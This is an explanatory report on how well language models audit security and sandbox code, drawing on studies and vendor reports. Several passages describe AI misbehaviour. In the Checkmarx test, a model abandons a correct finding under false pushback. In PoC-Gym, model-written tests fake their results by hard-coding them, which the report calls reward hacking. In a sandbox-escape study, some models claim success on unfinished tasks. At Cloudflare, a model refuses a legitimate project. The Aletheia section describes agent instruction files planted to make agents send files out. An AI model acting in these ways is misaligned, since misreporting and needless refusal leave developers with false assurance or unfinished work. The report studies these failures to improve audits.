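Five scans find more than twice as many flaws as one, so repeating scans is well worthwhile for finding flaws. But the model can't find more than 13, however many scans it runs. After five scans, the next will usually find nothing new, and a developer could easily conclude that few flaws remain, when on average there are still four, including three that the model can't find.

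Real scans may stop producing new findings sooner, because they are not independent of one another. In Snyk's test, Opus 4.6 at medium effort matched the same 25 of 44 reference findings (57%) in every scan, so the last four scans added none. The published recall is higher, at 68.0%, apparently because it averages over the fixtures. Semgrep found that repeating a prompt produced new findings at first but eventually returned old ones.

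Pooling scans also collects false reports, which already made up more than four-fifths of the findings in Semgrep's 2025 test. Several clean reports provide little assurance if each is weak evidence. With the first model from the illustration above, five clean reports would lower the chance of a flaw only from 30% to about 24%, even if the scans were independent. If the model cannot detect the flaw, the sixth report will be clean too. To find flaws that repeated scans keep missing, a developer has to change the review, for example by using a different model or including the module that launches the commands.

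### Stated confidence

Some products attach a confidence rating to each finding. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Anthropic's Claude Code Security rates both confidence and severity so that analysts can decide what to examine first. Such ratings are useful if they are calibrated, meaning that findings rated at 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time.

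The most relevant evidence from 2026 concerns code that models wrote themselves. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) collected 36,000 programs that three models had written for security-sensitive tasks. It compared the models' confidence that the code was secure with the results of tests that tried to exploit it. The models were often overconfident, and their calibration was worse for code in a full repository than for short, self-contained programs. Two of the models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are old, and judging one's own code may differ from auditing someone else's.

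Newer models remain overconfident on general test questions. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) reports that answers given with higher confidence are usually more accurate, but the stated percentages are too high. In a test with text and images, each of the eight models had an average confidence above its accuracy. The gap ranged from 10.1 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5, the best calibrated, to 59.6 points. The paper therefore uses confidence only to sort answers into groups, then has people check a sample from each group to estimate its accuracy. A security team could do the same with audit findings.

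None of these studies compares the confidence ratings on audit findings with the results of checking them, so it is unclear how reliable the ratings are. Two results suggest caution. Kwon's graders overturned every top severity grade in one test. In Checkmarx's second case, Opus 4.6 correctly found a way to bypass another OpenEMR patch, but when the tester falsely claimed that the bypass had failed, the model explained in convincing detail why a browser would block it. A developer who couldn't test the bypass might have left the flaw in place.

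A model can reach a correct verdict and explain it wrongly. In *Beyond True or False* (2026), the small model Llama-3.1-8b flagged over 80% of the vulnerable code samples but gave sound reasoning for fewer than 10%. A developer could not tell from a confidence rating for "vulnerable" whether the model had understood the flaw well enough to fix it. Products rate the findings they report, so a report with no findings has no confidence rating.

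### What a report should record

A developer can judge a clean report only with a record of what lies behind it. For the /work checker, the record might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Files read | The permission checker in full; lines 1 to 80 of the path module, which has 300 |
| Assumptions made | The path module resolves ".." before the checker runs; the sandbox covers shell commands but not the built-in Write tool |
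| Checks run | Traced the Write tool from the model's request to the file operation; ran no tests |
| Areas left out | Windows paths, hooks, and the retry of failed commands outside the sandbox |

Even if this report contains no findings, the developer can use it to decide what to do next. The model read only part of the file that the first assumption depends on. If that assumption is wrong, the checker lets the agent write outside /work.

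The list of files should come from the harness's log of tool calls, because the agents in Smyth and colleagues' tests often got it wrong when they wrote it themselves. It should also include line ranges, because in 17.8% of the runs where the agent opened every file, it read less than half of the lines. Assumptions are harder to extract from a log, so the model has to state them. Someone should check them against the code separately, as Liu and Gao did with their notes.

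Models can report honestly that a review was partial. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of 240 proofs line by line and named a group of 113 unread proofs as the main gap. It missed one of the three planted errors. Overall, the runs that disclosed their gaps missed 76.8% of the planted defects, a higher share than the runs that falsely claimed to have read everything. But their disclosures gave readers a reason to keep looking.

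## Reviews of real systems and comparisons with human experts

The strongest evidence for model review comes from 2026, when models found previously unknown flaws in live products. A model cannot have memorised these flaws, as it might have with the already known flaws in a benchmark, and finding them gives developers real vulnerabilities to fix.

### Eleven unknown flaws in Wasmtime

The discoveries most relevant to agent sandboxes were in Wasmtime, the WebAssembly sandbox. On 9 April 2026 its developers released fixes for 12 flaws. They had found 11 of these in a three-week search with language models, according to *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) from the Bytecode Alliance, the group behind the project. A user had come across the other in ordinary use. Of the 11 found with language models, two were critical because they let a program inside the sandbox reach memory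 outside it, seven were of moderate severity and two were low.

Wasmtime's developers write it in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and test it continuously with random input. Researchers have also formally verified one of its compilers, proving mathematically that its translation rules are correct. Despite these precautions, the April batch contained three times as many advisories as the project published in all of 2025, and it doubled the number of critical advisories in the project's history.

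People did much of the work. Engineers from Akamai, Mozilla, F5 and the University of California, San Diego, built a harness that runs several agents, wrote the prompts, and steered the models towards code they considered sensitive or tricky. They concentrated on the two compilers and on the parts of the runtime where Rust's memory checks are switched off. The harness then tried to reproduce each suspected flaw. The Bytecode Alliance doesn't say how many it failed to reproduce, so the search's precision can't be calculated. A team without the maintainers' knowledge of where to look would probably find fewer flaws.

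Some of the flaws were in places that conventional testing had only partly covered. Three involved text strings passed between components. The developers had written individual tests for valid and invalid strings, but their random tests used only valid ones. They concede that random tests with invalid strings could have found all three flaws. One of the critical flaws affected only a family of processors on which nobody continuously tested the compilers. The models still deserve credit for finding flaws that others could have found earlier, but their results also showed how uneven the earlier testing had been.

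New findings slowed after the first week, and there were none in the third. As with any repeated scan, this could mean that few flaws remained or that this search had found all it could.

### The flaws that came later

Six weeks after the April release, Crichton (2026), who had led the repair work in April, announced a fix for another high-severity flaw in *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21*. This time the flaw was in permission code. A program that uses Wasmtime can open a folder to sandboxed code and mark the files in it as read-only. GitLab's *CVE-2026-47261* (2026) records that sandboxed code could still empty such a file, because the function that opens files did not count emptying a file as writing when it checked permissions. The fix added one line. The flaw affected only programs that allowed changes to a folder but not to the files inside, and all four versions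 released on 9 April contained it.

Two more Wasmtime flaws followed. OSV's *JLSEC-2026-1368* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a similar omission. When sandboxed code linked or renamed a file, Wasmtime checked the folder permissions but not the matching file permissions, so the code could overwrite files it was only supposed to read. RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes* describes a flaw, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, that let code escape the permitted folders altogether. The developers also fixed both flaws in the version 24 series, the oldest series they had patched in April, so both were probably present during the three-week search.

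The engineers had directed the models mainly at the compilers and memory handling, a sensible choice because a mistake there can break the whole sandbox. These flaws were in other parts of the code, so they suggest that a successful search of some parts of a product is weak evidence that the rest is secure, not that the models read code badly. The file permissions are the part of Wasmtime that most resembles an agent's permission rules, and a one-line omission rated high severity survived there. A model might well have found it if someone had pointed one at that function, and perhaps that is how it was found in May.

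### Cloudflare's fifty repositories

Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a much broader search. Cloudflare ran Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had then given only to selected partners, on more than fifty of its own repositories. These included its runtime and its control plane, the software that manages the rest of the network.

A year earlier, Cloudflare had started by pointing an ordinary coding agent at a repository and asking it to find vulnerabilities. This produced findings but little coverage. Cloudflare guesses that one such session usefully covers about 0.1% of a 100,000-line repository before the context window fills up. That would be only 100 lines, so the guess presumably counts every combination of code location and attack type. Cloudflare got better findings when it told the model which function to examine, what kind of flaw to look for, where the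 trust boundary was and what earlier searches had covered.

It therefore built a pipeline around the model:

- One agent maps the repository and writes down its entry points and trust boundaries.
- About fifty "hunters" then work at the same time, each on one type of attack in one area. They also flag areas that they covered only thinly, and those go back into the queue.
- A separate agent, with a different prompt, tries to disprove each finding and cannot add findings of its own.
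- Further agents merge duplicates and, for flaws in shared libraries, trace whether an outsider's input can reach them.

Cloudflare found that models do better when asked separately whether code is buggy and whether an attacker can reach the bug. For the checker on the folder /work, one agent would determine whether it accepts a neighbouring folder, and another whether the sandbox would block the write anyway. An auditor who combines the two questions can easily dismiss a real bug because of a safeguard that covers only some of the tools.

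Cloudflare's staff handled every vulnerability through the company's usual process of triage, validation and repair. They also learned to test the model's patches before trusting them, because a few fixed the original bug but broke something else. The model refused to research one project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment, although the code was the same. In a pipeline with thousands of small tasks, an unnoticed refusal would leave a gap in coverage.

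Cloudflare does not say how many bugs this work found, but Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the total at 2,000, of which 400 were of high or critical severity. Anthropic adds that Cloudflare's team considers the false-positive rate better than that of human testers, but gives no rate for either. Cloudflare itself complains that models asked for bugs will report some "whether the code has any or not", and that hedged findings vastly outnumber solid ones. It credits Mythos Preview with fewer hedged findings and clearer instructions for reproducing them. Both accounts can be true if the favourable rate describes the findings that remained after filtering, though neither company states this.

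Cloudflare sells security products that provide the kind of layered defence it recommends. It also ran other frontier models through the same pipeline, and they found "a fair number" of the same bugs, but usually stopped before showing that an attacker could exploit the bugs. Some of the success is therefore due to the pipeline, but it is impossible to tell how much without the counts.

### Ninety per cent correct, on one count

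Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects is the only one of these large searches with a published count of rejected findings. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By May 2026, people had assessed 1,752 of those, mostly at six independent security firms. They confirmed 1,587 and rejected 165, a precision of 90.6%. This is far above the 14% and 18% that Semgrep measured for coding agents in 2025.

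The severity ratings were less reliable. The assessors agreed that 1,094 of the confirmed findings were high or critical. The other 493, almost a third, were real but less serious than the model had claimed, so a developer who relied on the ratings could fix less serious flaws first.

The 90.6% also applies only to a selected group of findings. It excludes the roughly 16,800 that the model rated medium or low, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose which of the 6,202 to assess first. Anthropic is also reporting on a model that it intends to sell.

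The security expert Bruce Schneier is suspicious of the figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he objects that developers have patched almost none of the reported flaws and that Anthropic withholds the details and asks for trust. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's numbers support his point about patches, since developers had fixed only 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws it had reported. Anthropic replies that the usual 90 days before disclosure had not passed and that volunteer maintainers are overloaded, with some asking for fewer reports. These reasons plausibly explain the delay, but they don't help outsiders check the findings.

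None of these totals separates out isolation or permission code. Mozilla, for instance, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Browsers depend on sandboxing, so some of the 271 may well have involved it, but the published figure gives no breakdown. Wasmtime is still the better example for isolation code, although its numbers are much smaller.

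People can also do much of the work even when the model does the searching. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how 11 security experts spent more than 500 hours and used 40 billion tokens over a month to test the model on source code and several other kinds of security work. Tenable, which sells security software, concludes that turning the many findings into lower risk requires human expertise.

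### One prompt for the whole of n8n

Checkmarx tried the approach that Cloudflare had abandoned. It sells code-scanning tools, so it benefits if a general-purpose model isn't enough on its own. In *Learning About LLM-Based Zero-Day Hunting with Claude Code’s Opus 4.6*, the company gave Claude Opus 4.6 the entire repository of n8n, a workflow automation tool, and asked it in a single prompt to search for vulnerabilities. The model used about 90% of the available tokens and reported eight vulnerabilities, six of which were false positives.

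The researchers then narrowed the task by giving the model particular pieces of code and some background, such as past vulnerabilities. The model found a real flaw in how n8n handles SVG files, an image format that can contain scripts. Several other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also found it.

Opus 4.6 then wrote that handling SVG files properly would resolve the issue. This was wrong because browsers can be made to run scripts from other file types too. The model had correctly identified SVG as dangerous but had not checked the other types, so a developer who followed its advice would have closed the ticket without fully fixing the vulnerability.

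The contrast between the broad and the narrow request agrees with Cloudflare's experience, but Checkmarx doesn't say how many false reports the narrow searches produced. It may have needed many attempts to get one good result. People also chose the code and the background, and knowing where to look is a large part of an auditor's skill.

Checkmarx also questioned whether models can handle large codebases, noting that a library in which Anthropic had advertised an Opus 4.6 discovery contains fewer than 2,000 lines, far fewer than typical commercial software. Models have since found flaws in Wasmtime and Firefox, which weakens this objection. However, experts first divided Wasmtime's code into manageable parts, roughly as Checkmarx recommends.

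### Fifteen models and one exposed key

The consulting firm EPAM tested whether language models could find a flaw that it already knew about. Its *AI security benchmark 2026* describes 21 runs with 15 models on a commercial codebase of more than 2,000 files and about 350,000 lines. EPAM sells software engineering services, so it has an interest in showing both that coding agents are useful and that they need engineers to direct them.

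The flaw involved an access key that began as a minor credential for internal use. Developers later included the key in the code that the application sends to users' browsers, where anyone can read it, but the servers still accepted it as proof that a request came from a trusted internal service. To see the problem, a reviewer had to connect the browser code to the server's check, much as an auditor of Codex has to connect an allow rule to the code that launches commands.

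EPAM's prompt told each model to focus on authentication, authorisation, the handling of access keys, and secrets exposed to browsers. This comes close to describing the flaw, although EPAM calls the prompt generic. The test therefore shows how well a model can follow a good hint through a large codebase, which is still useful in an audit when the developer already suspects a problem.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 94%, and GPT-5.5 reached 93%. The oldest models did poorly, with GPT-4.1 last at 21%. The scores combine discovery of the flaw with the quality of the evidence, the proposed repair and the severity rating. EPAM ran three of the cheaper models three times each:

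| Model | Found the flaw | Listed it first | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 86–88% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 73–80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 55–70% |

Haiku 4.5 found the exposed key every time but always placed something less important above it, such as default settings that developers had left in the repository. Opus 4.6 had a similar problem on a larger scale. Its 804-line report listed 47 findings, 11 of them marked critical, and scored 70%. GPT-5.5's report was 239 lines long.

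EPAM argues that burying a serious flaw in a long list of findings is worse than missing it, because the report creates "the illusion of competence" and directs people to less important work. This seems too strong, because a team that reads all 47 findings will eventually reach the serious one, but nobody can act on a flaw that isn't in the report. The argument applies better to teams that fix only the top few items, as many do.

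EPAM's ranking of models deserves little weight. Twelve of the 15 models were run only once, and Haiku's three runs differed by up to 15 points. Two of the models also ranked in the opposite order in the Airbnb test, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 found almost twice as many flaws in full repositories as Opus 4.7. In EPAM's test, Sonnet 4.6 scored 58%, far behind Opus 4.7. A test with one flaw can show that a model is capable of finding that flaw, but that isn't enough information for a developer choosing an auditor.

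### Models beside human specialists

Apart from the unquantified remark about Cloudflare's testers, none of these reports compares models with people on the same work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that in early March the best model it assessed at Anthropic was right 59% of the time when judging which weaknesses in a monitoring system matter, while a human specialist was right about 90% of the time on a subset of the same questions. The comparison predates the strongest current models and may no longer hold. People were still finding new weaknesses in such systems in October, when two researchers discovered a number of them at OpenAI, according to METR's *Updates* (2026).

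Judgement also varies greatly between models. In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) found that weaker models' verdicts often follow the submitter's description of a code change, while the strongest models more often check the code. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that some models claimed success on tasks they had not finished, while others never did. General advice about models is therefore of limited use to someone choosing one for an audit.

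### Finding one flaw and ruling out all of them

Teams have more reason to publish a successful search than one that produced only false alarms, unless they sell an alternative to the model. Among the reports above, the worst result for a model, two real findings out of eight, comes from a company that sells scanning tools. The published record therefore overrepresents both successes and failures that suit the publisher, and readers can't work out from it how often a typical search succeeds.

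Even an honest account of a successful search can't establish recall, because the total number of flaws is unknown. The search found 11 flaws in Wasmtime. If the three file-access flaws were all present in April, it found at most 11 of 14, or 79%. Each further discovery of a flaw that was present then will lower that maximum.

The two tasks also differ enormously in difficulty. Suppose that a permission checker has 10 flaws and that a review finds each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, and the chance of finding all of them is p¹⁰:

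| Chance of finding any given flaw | At least one of the ten | All ten |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | less than 0.001% |
| 60% | over 99.9% | 0.6% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 35% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 90% |

A reviewer in the top row misses seven flaws out of ten but will almost always find at least one real flaw. The much better reviewer in the third row still misses at least one flaw in about two reviews out of three. Real flaws vary in how hard they are to find, and the hard ones make finding every flaw even less likely. The discoveries in Wasmtime are compatible with any of the four rows.

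The two claims also need different evidence. A single demonstration proves that a flaw exists, even if the reviewer found it by luck. To rule out all flaws of some kind, a reviewer needs an argument that covers every possible input, and formal verification is the established way to get one. Such an argument can become outdated when the code changes, as happened with one of Wasmtime's critical flaws. The flaw was in the compiler whose translation rules researchers had proved correct. The developers changed some of those rules in version 32, and the changed rules contained the bug, but nobody updated the mathematical model behind the proof. When the team updated the mathematical model after the search, the verification software flagged the same bug that the language models had found.

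## Model review combined with tests that run the code

Running the code on chosen inputs takes much less work than proving it correct. It covers only those inputs, but it makes a model's report easier to check. Two developers could argue about the claim "This check accepts neighbouring folders". If the model instead predicts that the file will appear when the agent asks to write /work-private/test.txt, a single run can confirm or refute the prediction.

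Asking a second model to read the first one's report is a weaker check than running the code. According to *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026), the report can bias the model that judges it, and invented details are hard to recognise without checking them against the code. In Checkmarx's test, Opus 4.6 abandoned a correct finding as soon as a tester falsely claimed that the bypass had failed, a claim that a recorded run would have disproved.

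### Testing the check on /work

Suppose a model reads the permission checker and flags one line, the prefix test, as a possible flaw. Testing this requires a statement about the code's behaviour, called a property. Here the property could be that whenever the checker allows a write, the file that changes is inside /work. This doesn't mention prefixes or the module that normalises paths, so it applies to the product as a whole. Writing it down also makes explicit what the operator is assumed to want. If the operator meant to open /work-private as well, the property is wrong, and a test would appear to confirm a flaw that doesn't exist.

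The next step is to choose inputs. The simplest test tries the one path in the model's report. A property-based test generates many paths and searches for any that break the property, but its chance of finding one depends on how it generates them. If it makes up folder names from six random letters, about one name in 457,000 will begin with "work", so 1,000 tests would have about a 0.2% chance of exposing the flaw. A model that has read the code can aim the generator at neighbours of the allowed folder, paths with ".." and symbolic links.

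The test then runs in a disposable container or virtual machine that holds nothing valuable. It should send each request through the product's own Write tool, record the checker's answer, and compare the files before and after. It also needs controls. A write to /work/notes.txt should succeed and one to /home/notes.txt should fail, or else the checker may not have been working at all. For the suspect path, the result could be any of these:

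| Checker's answer | File outside /work | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Appears | The flaw is real in this configuration |
| Allow | Does not appear | The checker is wrong, but something else, perhaps the sandbox, stopped the write |
| Ask or deny | Does not appear | The claim is false for this path, and other paths remain untested |
| None recorded | Either | The request never reached the checker, so the test settles nothing |

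The last row describes a real danger when models write the tests. In *PoC-Gym* (2026), a model wrote tests for 20 known flaws in Java programs. Many appeared to work when they ran, but some had a hard-coded result or simulated the flaw in their own code, and an execution trace was needed to tell whether a run had reached the vulnerable location. *AnyPoC* (2026) classes this kind of problem as reward hacking, in which a model meets the measure of success without doing the task. For /work, a model could copy the prefix test into a short script and show that the script accepts a neighbouring folder. This would not show that the product does the same, because another module may reject the path first.

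Developers should also be careful about rejecting a claim when a test fails, because the flaw may be real and the test bad. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, points out that a review pipeline can raise its precision by discarding doubtful findings, and its report won't show how many of those were real. The pipeline should therefore record each rejected claim and the reason for rejecting it.

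Some claims cannot be tested because the necessary system isn't available. OpenAI's *Combining security scanners with the Agents SDK* (2026), a worked example for developers, never runs the application under review. It sensibly keeps a finding at "needs review" if a missing fact could change the verdict. In one case, the code did not verify the signature on a login token but did ask another service to verify the token. That service's code was not among the files, so the finding stayed open.

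### Anthropic's property-based tests

A model can also propose the properties itself. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, in a post published by Anthropic in January 2026) describes an agent that does this for Python code. The agent reads a module and its documentation, infers what should always be true, and writes tests that search for counterexamples. For instance, cutting a dictionary into slices and joining them again should return the original dictionary. The agent runs each test, considers whether a failure is a real bug or a bad test, and writes a report if it is convinced the bug is real.

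Their earlier workshop paper, *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), gives the detailed results. Claude Opus 4.1 produced 984 bug reports on 100 packages, at $5.56 each. The researchers reviewed 50 of them and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting to the package's developers. The model also scored its own reports. Of the 21 with the top score, 86% were valid and 81% were worth reporting.

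The 56% figure has a wide margin of error, from 42% to 70%. It may also be too high for the full set of reports, because the researchers sampled only from the top 80% by an earlier score. The figure covers bugs of every kind, so it doesn't measure precision for security flaws. Opus 4.1 is also several generations old.

The agent's instructions required a failing test in every report, but 44% of the reviewed reports were still wrong. A failing test proves that the code breaks a property, but the agent may be wrong to expect that property. For example, the agent assumed that a function for calculating the date of Easter should always return a Sunday, and found years in which it didn't. The package's maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function also supports an older calendar. An agent testing a deny rule on `git push` could make the same mistake by assuming that the rule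 should block every push. The two researchers who reviewed the reports also often disagreed at first. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

A passing test can also mislead the developer. One of the agent's tests could not fail because the agent had wrapped it in code that caught every error. When the agent rechecked the test, it removed the wrapper, and the test then failed and revealed a bug.

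### Aletheia and unnecessary permissions

Running the code can also help determine whether the rules give an agent more access than it needs. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this question for the instruction files that projects keep for coding agents, such as AGENTS.md. The paper calls these files rules, but they tell the agent in plain language how to build and test the project and don't grant any permissions. An attacker who can edit one may use it to make the agent ask for access to credentials or send files elsewhere.

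In their running example, a developer asks the agent to rename a function that adds up prices. The project's instruction file tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside server first. Aletheia handles this in four steps:

1. A language model translates the file into typed permissions, each of which pairs an action with a resource. The upload becomes three permissions: to read the archive, to run the transfer program, and to connect to the server.
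2. Aletheia builds a sandbox configuration with all the requested permissions, plus a fixed baseline for the task, such as editing the source code.
3. The agent does the task once with this full configuration, and once more for each permission with only that permission removed. A file that requests n permissions therefore needs n + 1 runs. Every run starts from the same copy of the project, and the agent still sees the instruction to upload.
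4. The same functional tests check the program after every run. They test whether the new name works, the old one is gone and the totals are still correct.

Aletheia calls permission p unnecessary if three conditions hold:

Pass(full) and Pass(without p) and Access(without p) ⊊ Access(full)

The first two mean that the task succeeds both with and without p. The third means that removing p takes some access away. Suppose the file also includes a request to read the whole project folder, which contains the archive. Removing the separate permission to read the archive then changes nothing, because the agent can still read it through the folder permission. A successful run after that removal is therefore no evidence that the agent didn't need to read the archive.

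Aletheia flags a file as suspicious if it finds at least one unnecessary permission. It flagged all 314 files containing attacks and 3 of 85 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 3.5%. Testing a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average.

These figures are excellent, but they come from one model, GPT-5.5, doing one task, renaming a function. A permission that is useless for that task may be essential for publishing a release. A flag therefore doesn't prove harmful intent, and Shi and colleagues recommend testing each file against the tasks it is meant for.

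The low false-alarm rate is also a little puzzling. Renaming a function requires so little access that almost any extra permission should be unnecessary. Perhaps most of the harmless files asked for nothing beyond the baseline, or for tools that the test environment didn't have. Shi and colleagues do not report how many permissions each file requested. If the files asked for almost nothing, a much simpler program that flags every request beyond the baseline might have done about as well. Shi and colleagues plan to compare Aletheia with other defences but have not yet done so.

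A single task also can't show that a permission is necessary. An agent that fails without the permission may have failed because it chose a bad plan or ran out of turns. And an agent that can do without each of two permissions may still need one of them. For example, an agent with two editing tools can lose either one, but not both.

Aletheia also relies on the sandbox to enforce its configuration, so it cannot find a flaw like the one in the /work checker. It could help with the permission rules that users write, though Shi and colleagues did not try this. For example, a team at OpenAI that had allowed every command beginning with "python" could rerun its usual tasks without that rule. If all the tasks succeeded, the team would have a good reason to remove the rule.

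### Several reviewers before the test

People usually test for flaws that somebody already suspects, so the review before the tests should flag as many real flaws as possible. Adding reviewers can help. Kwon reports that a single session covered 57% of the defects in a set of five files, while a panel of three sessions, each with a different persona, covered 84%.

The files came from Kwon's own project. Kwon does not say how many defects they contained or who identified them, and leaves the details to a companion paper still in preparation. It is also unclear whether the personas made any difference, because three identical sessions would probably also have found more defects than a single session. Pooling scans usually finds more defects, up to a limit.

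A later experiment gives more reason for doubt. Kwon planted defects in eight pieces of code and ran each version of a review pipeline three times on each piece, for 24 chances to find a defect. In two versions, a second pass kept everything the first had found and raised the total from 15 to 18 in one and from 20 to 22 in the other. All the gains came from one piece of code. The first passes of these two versions used identical prompts, yet their totals differed by five, which is more than either second pass added. At least part of the jump from 57% to 84% could therefore be luck.

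Agreement among the models in a panel doesn't confirm a finding either. In Snyk's test, all 25 scans of one small application reported a database injection in code that never ran the query. Kwon argues that the final verdict should be based on evidence from outside the models, such as an exact passage of the source code or the result of running it, because several models can make the same plausible mistake.

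### Vendors' claims for run-time validation

Companies that sell run-time testing report large gains from it. In *AI code review has come a long way*, Chaddha and Cao ran four tools on three web applications. Neo, made by the security vendor ProjectDiscovery, reads the code and tests the running application, while Claude Code only read the code. Both used Opus 4.6. The other two tools, conventional scanners from Snyk and Invicti, found none of the high or critical flaws. ProjectDiscovery's researchers confirmed 74 flaws across all four tools. Neo found 66 of them and Claude Code found 41. Claude Code also raised 24 more false alarms.

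In one of those false alarms, Claude Code reported that ordinary users might be able to make themselves administrators by adding an extra field to a profile update. Running the application showed that this failed, because an earlier component discarded every field not on a short approved list. A module that normalises paths could make the /work checker safe in the same way.

The size of the advantage is less certain. ProjectDiscovery had the applications built, ran the tools and judged the findings. Its post gives two different totals for the findings it judged, 115 and 112. Neo also had a longer prompt and worked through several rounds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of running the code. The 74 flaws include only those that at least one of the tools found, so Neo's recall could be lower than 89% (66 of 74).

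### ShellPlan runs the plan it approves

Another approach is to design a checker that needs less auditing. Many of the flaws Li measured in vendors' checkers arise because the checker and the shell each interpret the same text. Li's replacement, ShellPlan, translates a command once into a structured plan that lists the programs to start, their arguments and the files to open. If the plan passes the checks, ShellPlan starts those programs itself instead of passing the text to a shell. If it can't translate part of the command, it asks the user.

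This alone would not stop a permitted program from doing something unexpected, such as writing a file. ShellPlan therefore specifies which options and how many file names each of 20 common programs may receive, and asks the user about anything else. Some arguments, such as those that come from a variable, are known only during the run, so ShellPlan checks them again then.

Li proves two theorems about the design. The first shows that ShellPlan directly starts only programs from the plan it approved, apart from a few fixed read-only checks of its own. The second limits which files those programs can write, assuming that the user's environment and the programs outside the project are trustworthy and that each of the 20 programs behaves as its description states. An auditor of ShellPlan can therefore concentrate on the translation, the descriptions and the assumptions, and doesn't have to search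 for dangerous disagreements between two parsers.

ShellPlan can still misread a command, but the consequences are usually milder. In one case it printed "test=" where the shell would have printed "test=hello world", but no unapproved program ran.

In Li's tests, ShellPlan let through none of 4,174 attack commands under read-only rules. It asked a person about 12 of 161 harmless commands, fewer than the strictest vendors' checkers did. When nobody was there to answer, agents using ShellPlan completed 74 of 100 ordinary tasks, compared with 93 without any checker. Most of the drop came from four smaller models, which went from 33 to 18 of 40 tasks, while six large models went from 60 to 56 of 60. On recorded sessions of another agent, OpenHands, ShellPlan approved none of 108 read-only steps because each began by changing folders, which ShellPlan does not support.

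### Three audits of ShellPlan

Li audited three successive versions of ShellPlan, reading the code line by line and fuzzing it with many generated inputs. The first audit found 15 root causes, 8 of which affected security. The second found 18, 6 of which affected security.

A developer who had stopped after repairing the first 15 would have released a checker with at least six security flaws, and might have felt confident because the audit had found so much. Li does not say how many of the second batch were there from the start and how many the repairs introduced. Some were of a different kind, such as a timing flaw in which an attacker replaces a folder with a link after ShellPlan has approved the write. The first batch had included ways to reach files outside the project through a second name for the same file.

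In the third audit, Li tried 43 new security probes, 21 of which would have had a forbidden effect in an ordinary shell. None succeeded against the programs that ShellPlan describes. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because even if 13% of such attacks worked, 21 independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time. Li's probes were also not a random sample of what an attacker might try.

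The third audit also left an edge case: when the agent had permission to write in the project, ShellPlan failed to recognise a specially prepared folder of git data and allowed changes to its settings. This might have been serious, because git can run programs named in those settings. In 52 follow-up commands, an ordinary shell ran hidden programs 20 times, but ShellPlan's other checks prevented this every time.

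Li found more problems by going beyond these audits. The wrong output "test=" appeared only when Li tested with 1,523 commands that other people had written. Li also connected ShellPlan to the real Codex and found that Codex ran git outside the sandbox at startup, before the model's first turn. Git then ran a program specified by the untrusted project, which no command checker could have stopped. In another test, a second program kept swapping a folder for a link while ShellPlan wrote to it. ShellPlan wrote nothing outside the project in 1,000 rounds, but 741 of them ended in an error that it did not handle.

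If an audit finds many problems, that is therefore a reason to do another. If it finds none, the next audit should use something new, such as other people's commands or the finished product, because repeating the same probes would mostly test what Li had already repaired. Li also audited his design himself all three times, and an outsider might look in different places.

### What a passing test leaves open

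Tests cover only the inputs that someone chose or a generator produced. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a benchmark that runs attacks against model-written code, cautions that code which passes may still be vulnerable to inputs the tests never try. Sometimes a tester can cover one narrow question completely. Li tested 1,213 options of the programs that ShellPlan describes, checking whether ShellPlan's account of which options take the next word as their value matched the programs' behavior, and found no mismatches. This result answers only that question for the versions tested, and later versions might behave differently.

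The test environment can also differ from the one where people use the agent. Li's tests ran on Linux with one version of one shell. Suppose an operator forbids writing to /work/secrets. On Linux, /work/Secrets is normally a different folder, but on a Mac with the usual settings it is the same one. A checker that treats upper and lower case letters as different would pass the test on Linux but fail to protect the folder on a Mac.

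The isolation that makes a test safe can also distort the result. If the test container blocks every write outside /work, the prefix flaw will seem harmless, because the container stops the write that the checker allowed. The developer might then wrongly conclude that the product's own sandbox blocked the write.

A test can check code only against stated intentions. The property about /work would still hold if the agent overwrote every file in the folder, including a week of work that the operator assumed was safe. Whether that is a flaw depends on what the operator wanted the permission to cover, and a model can find that out only by asking the operator.
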